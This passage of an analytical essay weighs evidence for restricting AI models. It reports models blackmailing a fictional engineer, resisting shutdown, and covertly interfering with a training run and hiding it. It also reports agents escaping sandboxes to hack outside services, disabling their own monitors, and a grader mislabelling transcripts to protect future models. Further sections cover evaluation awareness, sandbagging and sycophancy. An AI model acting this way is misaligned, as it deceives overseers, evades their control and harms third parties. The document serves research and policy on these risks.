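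Liu states this problem as a theorem in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (2026). An evaluator runs a fixed set of tests, sees only the transcripts, and wants to certify that a model's risk in deployment is below some limit. Suppose some situations can arise in deployment but never in the tests. An unsafe model could then behave exactly like a safe one in every situation the tests can reach and fail in the others. Both models would produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities, so any procedure that certifies the safe model would certify the unsafe one just as often. The evaluator has made no statistical mistake, and a larger sample from the same tests would not fix the problem.

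The models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 were close to a real example of a danger that testing can miss. A tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 could have run any number of tests without discovering the problem.

If the tests do reach *B*, but only with probability ε per episode, Liu shows that an evaluator needs on the order of 1/ε episodes to have a fixed chance of detecting the problem. The chance that *n* episodes all miss *B* is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of reaching it at least once requires about 3/ε episodes, similar to the rule of three. If *B* comes up once in a million test episodes, the evaluator needs about three million episodes.

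The theorem says that an unsafe twin can exist, not that one is likely. For most products the twin is a far-fetched possibility, and Liu accepts that behavioral tests remain useful for finding bugs and for estimating risk in the situations they cover. What they can't do alone is certify safety everywhere else, which is one reason some researchers want to cap the weight of behavioral tests in safety decisions. A certificate needs what Liu calls "bridge assumptions", which connect the tested situations to the untested ones:

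- The evaluator can expand the tests until they cover the situations that deployment will produce, for example by replaying real tasks at full length.
- Structural restrictions can exclude the unsafe twin. An agent with no network connection can't attack another company's servers, whatever it might be inclined to do.
- Trusted evidence that isn't behavioral can help distinguish the twins. The probes that detected the planted year trigger are an example, though someone had to know which trigger to look for.

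Each of these can be wrong, and a developer who relies on one should be able to say how it would find out.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is an especially difficult form of Liu's problem, because a model that can distinguish a test from real use can behave differently in the two. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for it before the model's public release in July 2026. Forkast reports that 16% of the model's samples included a statement that it was in an alignment evaluation, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

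That drop alone doesn't show that the model notices tests less often, because Apollo counted only stated awareness. A model that notices just as often but mentions it less would also score lower. Anthropic's experiments with putting activations into words had already found signs of awareness in coding tests where Claude never wrote that it suspected anything. For audits in simulated deployments, Anthropic's researchers choose their main examples from transcripts in which the model does not say it is being evaluated, but they consider this far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

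The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. If it does, a clean result overstates how safe the model is, and the 3/*n* bound no longer describes real use. A capability test is misleading in the same way if the model deliberately does badly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks.

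Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. A passage quoted in the newsletter onexerxes describes what researchers found in the reasoning of Google's Gemini models when they misbehaved in artificial settings. Gemini often took the setting for a hacking puzzle, which is meant to be solved by unconventional methods, or for a simulation with no consequences. It had recognized that the situation was fake and behaved worse as a result. A clean result on a test like that would be more reassuring than usual. Testers therefore need to know how the model interpreted the test's purpose, as well as whether it recognized the test. If a developer has a clean result but doesn't know how the model interpreted the test, it is safer to assume that the result is too optimistic.

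### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Claude Mythos Preview rested on a different kind of evidence from the Opus 4 decision, with which it is sometimes grouped. The company cited a leap in the model's ability to hack, which is a claim that a dangerous capability was present. An outside review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), partly supported this claim. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

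Anthropic could not rule out that ordinary users would do serious damage with these abilities, so it kept the model inside Project Glasswing. This restriction was much heavier than the one on Opus 4, because the public had no access to the model. It ended in a sense on June 9, when the public got access to Fable 5, a model of the same class.

### Astra and the August pause

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra model followed an accident in July 2026, when some of the company's models broke out of their controlled environment during a test of hacking ability and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also got into four other services. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Astra was not among the models involved,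 which were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of two thresholds in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's evidence at that point was a few days of internal evaluations and expert judgment.

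OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a model at the lower level, "High", before the company deploys it, and for a Critical model during development too. A result on Astra could therefore interrupt research even though the model was unreleased. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

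Eleven days later the company disclosed a broader restriction. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company cited both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra evaluations as reasons.

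It is hard to tell how much each contributed. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, but two weeks later it said the pause came after that incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the halt to July, which would put its start before the Astra finding. The August 7 measures are therefore the better example of a restriction imposed because danger could not be ruled out. The training pause also had serious evidence of danger behind it, since OpenAI's models had just attacked another company.

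OpenAI wrote that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The monitoring uses some internal evidence, since classifiers read the model's activations at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity, even if nobody has explained the behavior.

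By September 1, 25 days after saying it could not rule out dangerous capabilities, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had them, so the early caution looks right in hindsight. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

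OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28 and planned to release Astra soon after September 1. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The case for release depended on a new absence claim, that the safeguards were good enough.

One piece of evidence for that claim came from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong and set traps around them to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, triggered the traps in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI's post does not say how many tests it ran, so we cannot use the rule of three to estimate how high Astra's true rate could be. Even a hundred clean tests would be compatible with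 a rate of 3%. Astra may also have recognized that it was being tested, because the test was modeled on a notorious incident.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's own models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection. The two companies disagreed about whether safeguards could be enough while training continued. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the length of a pause matters less than whether a company gives itself enough time to meet a reasonable standard.

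### The September pause and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI paused again a few weeks later, when one of its bridge assumptions failed. On September 20 an agent in a training run, which was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and this one relied on a structural restriction that turned out to be flawed. OpenAI stopped the run, then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and carried out further attacks on the system. The pause ended on October 1. The agent's conduct was fairly harmless, but OpenAI was right to treat it as more serious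 because the safety case depended on such access being impossible.

On September 30, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google did this to prevent misuse by hackers, and that it also voluntarily gave the US government early access. Koray Kavukçuoğlu, the company's chief AI architect, called for a "phased approach" to capabilities at this level. A phased release gives a developer some of the incident data that tests can't supply, at a scale where a failure does less damage. But vetted experts are not much like the public, so their good conduct is weak evidence of what other users would do.

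### Would this rule restrict everything?

Danger cannot strictly be ruled out for any AI system, or for much other software. If no finite set of tests can prove that a danger is absent, a rule that restricts whatever hasn't been proved safe would restrict everything, and critics could fairly call it a ban.

Defenders of thresholds reply that the developer is asking whether a model can do one specified thing, not trying to prove that it is harmless. The developer can often rule out that one capability with reasonable confidence, because hard tasks depend on easier ones. A model that can't exploit a published flaw with the documentation in front of it is very unlikely to break into a hardened operating system through several unknown flaws. The record supports this reply. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 3.7 under the same policy that led it to restrict Opus 4, and it ruled out the need for the next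 level of protection for Opus 4. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High rather than Critical.

This seems a good answer for capabilities, with two qualifications. A model may fail an easy task because the testers prompted it badly, so the inference is only as good as their effort to get its best performance. The threshold also has to be public for outsiders to check the claim. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic ruled out the need for "ASL-4" safeguards for Opus 4 without having publicly defined ASL-4, although its 2023 policy had promised a definition by that stage. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision. Even so, it is hard to evaluate a claim that a model falls short of an unpublished standard.

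The answer is much weaker for propensities. No failure on an easy task can show that a model will never attack a third party's servers, and a highly capable model could behave well in every test but badly in a situation nobody tried. Liu's theorem applies fully to propensities, and a developer has to rely on containment and monitoring, as OpenAI did after July.

Whether a restriction is justified also depends on how much harm it would do. "Cannot rule out" might describe a probability of one in a million or one in three, and by the inequality from the first section, a restriction could be justified at the second but not the first. If needlessly filtering some questions about weapons would do a ten-thousandth as much harm as the attack it might prevent, the filter is worthwhile at any probability above about one in 10,000. Opus 4's classifiers plausibly met that standard. A halt to training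 requires a higher probability because it does more harm, and OpenAI had stronger evidence by the time it imposed one. Withdrawing a product that millions of people already depend on requires a higher probability still, and I doubt that a failure to rule out danger would often be enough without some positive sign of it.

Anthropic has since acted on a forecast. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

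As with Opus 4, acting early helps because safeguards take time to build. But outsiders can't rerun a forecast the way they can rerun a test. Five days before the filing, the independent evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, which suggests that some of the acceleration was already observable. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

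## Blackmail and shutdown experiments: when the meaning of a behavior is disputed

The disputes over Fable 5 and Astra were mostly about what a model could do, and more tests could settle them. The dispute over two experiments from 2025 is about why models acted as they did. Researchers agree that some models blackmailed a fictional employee and that some kept working after a notice of imminent shutdown, but they disagree about whether the models had aims of their own, were playing a part in a story, or were trying to follow confusing instructions.

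### The blackmail study

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called "agentic misalignment", in which an AI agent deliberately does something harmful to reach a goal or avoid replacement. As Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, the researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the company's internal email that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model's only real options were to accept the replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

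Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models canceled an emergency alert and let an executive die. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived" and acknowledged forcing the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real work usually offers other options. The 96% rate therefore applies to one carefully built situation and doesn't show how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone.

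The blackmail rate also varied with whether the model treated the situation as real. In one version, Anthropic's researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being evaluated. The researchers didn't assign runs to these groups, so this is a correlation. A later experiment came closer to showing a cause. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of evaluation awareness raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Both results suggest that a low blackmail rate on this test makes a model look somewhat safer than it is.

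### What newer models do

Newer models rarely resort to blackmail in the original scenario, partly because developers have trained against it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic got Sonnet 4.5's rate close to zero by training it on similar dilemmas. But in very different situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Once a developer trains a model on a test, a good score is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave in other situations.

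Training the older Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave lowered its average rate of misbehavior across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement. These conversations looked little like the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

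Kutasov and colleagues think the older models blackmailed mainly because their safety training was almost entirely chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. In their view, a model given an email account in a fictional office conflict fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI. They support this with the finding that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs also lowered the rate of misbehavior.

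*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a rerun of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on models from several companies. None of the 48 runs ended in the harmful action, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 6%. A length limit cut off some of the blackmail runs before the model had finished deciding. The scenarios are now famous, and the paper calls for harder, less public ones.

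Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in invented deployments and found several. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company had to run a training experiment it had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs, although all of them sometimes intervened openly without permission. The researchers had refined this scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they caution against using the figures to rank models. Still, covert interference in 11 of 20 runs is too frequent to dismiss as a one-off.

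### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported in 2025 that some models resisted being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes the fuller follow-up study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

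An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether the models were trying to survive or to finish their work. They experimented on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment, running each version 1,000 times. They counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's.

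| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown notice may appear and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has finished its task | 100% |

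With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in 500 runs. If Gemini had been protecting its own existence, the threat of replacement should have made it resist more, and finishing the math should have made little difference. Its written reasoning also fits the simpler explanation. When it failed to comply, the reasoning mentioned needing to complete the task or save its progress. In a third of the failures without a warning, the reasoning raised the possibility that getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle.

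Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the experiment points to a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions much more than to a model with its own agenda. They didn't rule out a mild preference for survival, or claim that their clarified instructions would work everywhere. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well, even in Google DeepMind's environment.

A critic replied in the comments that clear instructions may outweigh a model's reasons for resisting shutdown without removing them. Staying on is useful for almost any task, so a capable model might keep finding reasons to resist wherever its instructions don't rule it out. One of the researchers answered that a drive to finish the assigned task explains all the results, and that this experiment is no longer evidence for a more general drive.

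Both explanations fit the table. They lead to different predictions about long, loosely specified tasks, which the experiment didn't include. But both imply that an agent with an unfinished task may interfere with a shutdown that its instructions don't mention, so anyone deploying one should keep the means of stopping it out of its reach.

### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticizes this kind of work more broadly. It compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe delighted researchers by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically analyzed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence"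 was 16 signs begging for an orange, and found that the trainers had been prompting his signs without noticing.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that AI researchers also rely too much on striking anecdotes. In a well-known example, GPT-4 supposedly decided to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about being human. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

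Many studies also lack a control condition that could rule out a more mundane explanation. One study of models cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as hacks, though these may have just been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues also think some scenarios lead the model toward the result. They note that the blackmail study, according to its own supplementary material, closed off other ways to reach the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

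Their most fundamental objection is that researchers use words such as "willing" and "pretending" without a theory of what would count as evidence for them. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down has contradictory instructions. Its wavering between them sounds sinister mainly because of the story, since nobody would be alarmed if it wavered in the same way over which of two desserts to recommend. A model that plays a villain convincingly also hasn't shown a wish to hurt people, any more than an actor who plays a gangster has.

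The Google DeepMind results support the complaint about controls, because a few changes to the instructions removed most of the apparent evidence for self-preservation. The complaint about anecdotes applies less to the blackmail study, which reported rates for many models, and even less to Lynch and colleagues' follow-up, which includes repeated runs, public transcripts and some careful controls.

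### Replies from people who want to act early

Some defenders of the experiments reply that a single example is enough when the worst case is a catastrophe. Summerfield and colleagues answer that when a tennis player calls a good serve out, one bad call could be a mistake, and only a pattern would suggest cheating. This is a good answer to claims about a model's propensity, but one example is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, provided that others can reproduce it.

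Another reply is that demands for better evidence can delay needed regulation. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), who want stricter standards themselves, acknowledge in *Position* that this happened with tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. They think decision-makers can act on uncertain evidence as long as nobody describes it as settled. Summerfield and colleagues similarly object to letting the size of a danger influence an assessment of whether it exists. In the inequality from the first section, a possible catastrophe increases *M*, which lowers the probability needed for a restriction, but it gives no reason to raise *p*.

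*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts much of the criticism of laboratory scenarios but maintains that the experiments still point to concerning behavior. It calls for researchers to separate capability from propensity more clearly and recommends monitoring real incidents to fill the gap in evidence.

### When a restriction needs a motive

Almost any model that can write a persuasive email is capable of blackmail, so that capability is a poor reason to restrict one model rather than another. The blackmail study is useful because it suggests something about models' propensity to blackmail in a particular kind of situation. It supports limiting an agent that can read private email, send messages without approval and pursue a goal that conflicts with someone's plans, but not withdrawing the same model from people who use it to edit essays.

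Neither limit requires a view about what the model wants. The coding agent that deleted a customer's files and reported that the job went well may have misread an instruction to clean up a folder, or it may have deleted the files because they showed an error that could lead the company to replace it. Either way, the customer loses the files and the company has the same reason to take away the agent's ability to delete. OpenAI likewise paused access to its long-running model because of what the model did in use.

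The company does need to know the motive before it says that the agent destroyed evidence to protect itself. The deletion alone can't support that claim, because a confused agent would have done the same thing.

The explanation also affects how broad the restriction should be and when it can end. If the agent was confused, clearer instructions and a range of tests with ambiguous wording might be enough for the company to restore the feature. If it had a goal of its own, blocking deletion might only lead it to hide the error another way, and the company should trust its reports and clean test results less. A company that can't tell which explanation is right can still take the worse one into account. A 10% chance that the agent is hiding its mistakes could justify closer monitoring everywhere, even if it wouldn't justify a public accusation.

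Gupta and colleagues similarly match evidence to decisions. They think a documented behavior can justify monitoring, disclosure and further investigation. Evidence that the behavior reliably causes harm in realistic use makes a stronger case for restricting deployment, and causal evidence is appropriate for a safety case that has to hold in new conditions. They also say that the right threshold depends on the relative harm of the two possible errors, which lowers it for restrictions that impose little burden. Requiring a person to approve an agent's outgoing email is such a small burden that the blackmail results are probably enough to justify it for agents with access to sensitive messages, even though no real person was harmed.

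### Telling explanations apart without opening the model

Researchers can often learn more about why a model did something by changing its instructions and running it again. In the shutdown experiments, this produced evidence that favored confusion as the explanation. Lynch and colleagues used the same method to study blackmail, and their results were more worrying.

Researchers showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, the researchers said that developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave as Sonnet had. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When they said instead that transcripts labeled "compliant" would be used this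 way, the error rate fell to 3.3%, although the transcripts and the correct label were the same.

The stated consequence of the label evidently caused most of Opus 4.8's errors, since merely misunderstanding the question should have led to about as many mistakes in both versions. The model sometimes cited that consequence in its written reasoning, and it still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of attempts when the prompt let it decline to answer. Ambiguity also contributed, because a stricter definition of compliance greatly reduced the errors. GPT-5.5 made far fewer mistakes, at 11.1%, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend.

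This evidence is enough to justify requiring checks when Opus 4.8 grades transcripts for training, at least when it knows how developers will use the grades. It doesn't establish whether the model has a lasting goal of protecting future models or produces this reasoning only when a prompt raises the subject.

Changing the prompt helps only if researchers can recreate the situation and the competing explanations predict different results. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for two incidents that October. It had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. A reconstruction of a real incident may omit the detail that mattered, or the agent may recognize it as a test. The two kinds of agent will also behave identically whenever monitoring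 obstructs the task. To tell them apart, researchers would need tasks in which evading the monitor brings no other benefit.

### Would evidence from inside the model persuade anyone?

Internal evidence might help where behavior is ambiguous, but Ryan Greenblatt doubts it would persuade decision-makers without support from behavior. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Greenblatt imagines a detector that reads a model's internal state and indicates that an action the model proposes would have terrible consequences, which the model probably intends. People who examine the action can't see the harm, even after an explanation. Greenblatt expects too few of them would accept a costly response, such as withdrawing the model, even if the detector had strong scientific support.

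The argument has several qualifications. Greenblatt says only that evidence must rest partly on behavior, so evidence of malign internal reasoning could be enough if the reasoning also predicts what the model does. Internal methods could help researchers find an input that makes the model do something visibly bad, although a determined enough search might make any model look bad. Employees who trust a detector could take more precautions without having to convince anyone else, and a company could commit in advance to acting on the detector's readings. Greenblatt also accepts that good behavioral evidence may not persuade people.

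One commenter on *To be legible* objected by comparing internal evidence to an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, which doctors sometimes act on before a patient has any outward symptoms. Another complained that Greenblatt had mostly asserted the conclusion and could have looked at how governments responded to evidence about tobacco or ozone-depleting chemicals. Greenblatt acknowledged that the argument needed more explanation. He also pointed out that Dario Amodei seems to disagree with it, since Amodei's essay on interpretability treats analysis of a model's internals as the main way to get definitive evidence of scheming. A commenter suggested reconciling the two views by using what researchers learn from the model's internals to produce a behavioral demonstration.

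The EEG comparison is the best of these objections. But doctors trust certain EEG patterns because they have seen what happened to many earlier patients who had them, and detectors of AI deception have no comparable record. When Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on honest material, the probes often raised false alarms over open sarcasm, or over a model translating a deceptive line at a user's request. An official shown a reading from such a probe would be right to ask what the model had done.

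For now, companies can use internal evidence most easily as a reason to look more closely, as OpenAI does when it monitors Astra.

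## Chatbots and vulnerable users: acting on reports of harm

The blackmail experiments threatened only fictional people. Since 2025, companies and lawmakers have also restricted chatbots because of reports that they harmed real people, including users who became delusional or killed themselves after long conversations. These reports often include the chatbot's exact words, but they rarely show how the person would have fared without it.

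### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions. Researchers call this excessive agreement "sycophancy". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitoring early use over the weekend could see by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

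OpenAI's tests had given little warning. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the user data and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when the user data look good.

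The company offered a tentative explanation only after the withdrawal. It suspected that several changes had combined badly, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The explanation was about how the model was trained, and nobody traced the flattery to a process inside it.

OpenAI was right to roll back the GPT‑4o update without waiting for proof that its flattery had injured anyone. If the concern had been mistaken, the rollback would have done very little harm, because users got back the model they had been using the week before. Leaving a dangerous model in place could have been serious, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Given that difference, a fairly small probability of harm was enough to justify the rollback.

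### Character.AI's ban for minors

Character.AI lets people chat with fictional characters, many of them made by other users. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that on October 29, 2025 the company announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The ban took effect by November 25. Before then, the company limited minors to two hours of chat a day and gradually lowered that limit. It also introduced age checks.

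The company offered little public evidence. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it cited news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Futurism noted that the announcement cited no internal safety research and did not mention the lawsuits against the company.

One of those lawsuits concerns Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide minutes after an exchange with one of the company's bots. Two Texas families also alleged that a bot encouraged a child to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

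Users lost much more from this restriction than from the GPT-4o withdrawal. It affected about 10% of the service's 20 million users, and they had no earlier version to go back to. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that losing the chatbots could itself put some young people at risk of self-harm. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the ban but raised a similar concern about suddenly cutting off children who had become emotionally dependent.

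Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million, which the company attributed to high development costs. The bankruptcy should not be read as a judgment on the ban or the product's safety.

In early December a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) adds that a Disney affiliate will pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and certain other assets. The court will consider the sales on December 7 and 8, and if it approves them, the service will keep running. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

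### Laws and lawsuits in 2026

States have started to impose their own restrictions. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, describes New York's ban and a California law, signed in September, that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, adds that California's new measures also limit chatbot sessions.

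New York's law, signed on October 28, bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. A companion chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person, has emotions or has an actual relationship with the child, and it may not use flattery or encourage secrecy. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers will have to offer several ways to check age. Xinhua reports in *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and a court could also shut a chatbot down.

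Because the law bans behaviors, the attorney general could presumably prove a violation with a transcript, without showing that the exchange hurt anyone. Whether a chatbot has broken the law therefore depends on how the law defines those behaviors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and a violation begins.

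Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law on October 14. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they claim that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many competitors lack and that no system can be perfect. To win damages for injuries, the states may have to show that ChatGPT caused them, which is much harder than showing what it wrote.

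### Why case reports can't show a raised risk

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot and it has no effect on suicide. At an annual rate of 14 per 100,000, roughly the US rate, about 1,400 of them will still die by suicide each year. Many will have used the chatbot in their last days, and some will have told it how they felt.

If the chatbot instead prevented one suicide in ten, there would still be about 1,260 deaths, more than enough for a newspaper to report one every day. If it raised the rate by a tenth, there would be about 1,540. Readers of the individual stories could not tell these three situations apart, so dozens of well-documented deaths are compatible with a chatbot that saves lives on balance.

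Counting all the suicides among users would show whether there were more than expected, but not whether the chatbot caused the excess. The total would vary by chance by about 75 either side of the expected 1,400, so 1,540 would stand out. However, distressed people may seek out chatbots because chatbots are free, private and available at any hour. If users were already a tenth more likely than average to die by suicide, 1,540 deaths would be expected even if the chatbot did no harm. Only a comparison with similar people who don't use the chatbot could show whether it contributed.

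When a user dies minutes after talking to a chatbot, the timing is weaker evidence of cause and effect than it seems. Someone who chats for five hours a day does almost everything shortly after a conversation, whether or not the conversation influenced it.

Doctors' reports have the same limits. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a chatbot that supported a patient's delusions. The doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that such cases can suggest hypotheses but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

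### What transcripts add

A transcript shows exactly what the chatbot contributed to a conversation. Few other products leave such a record.

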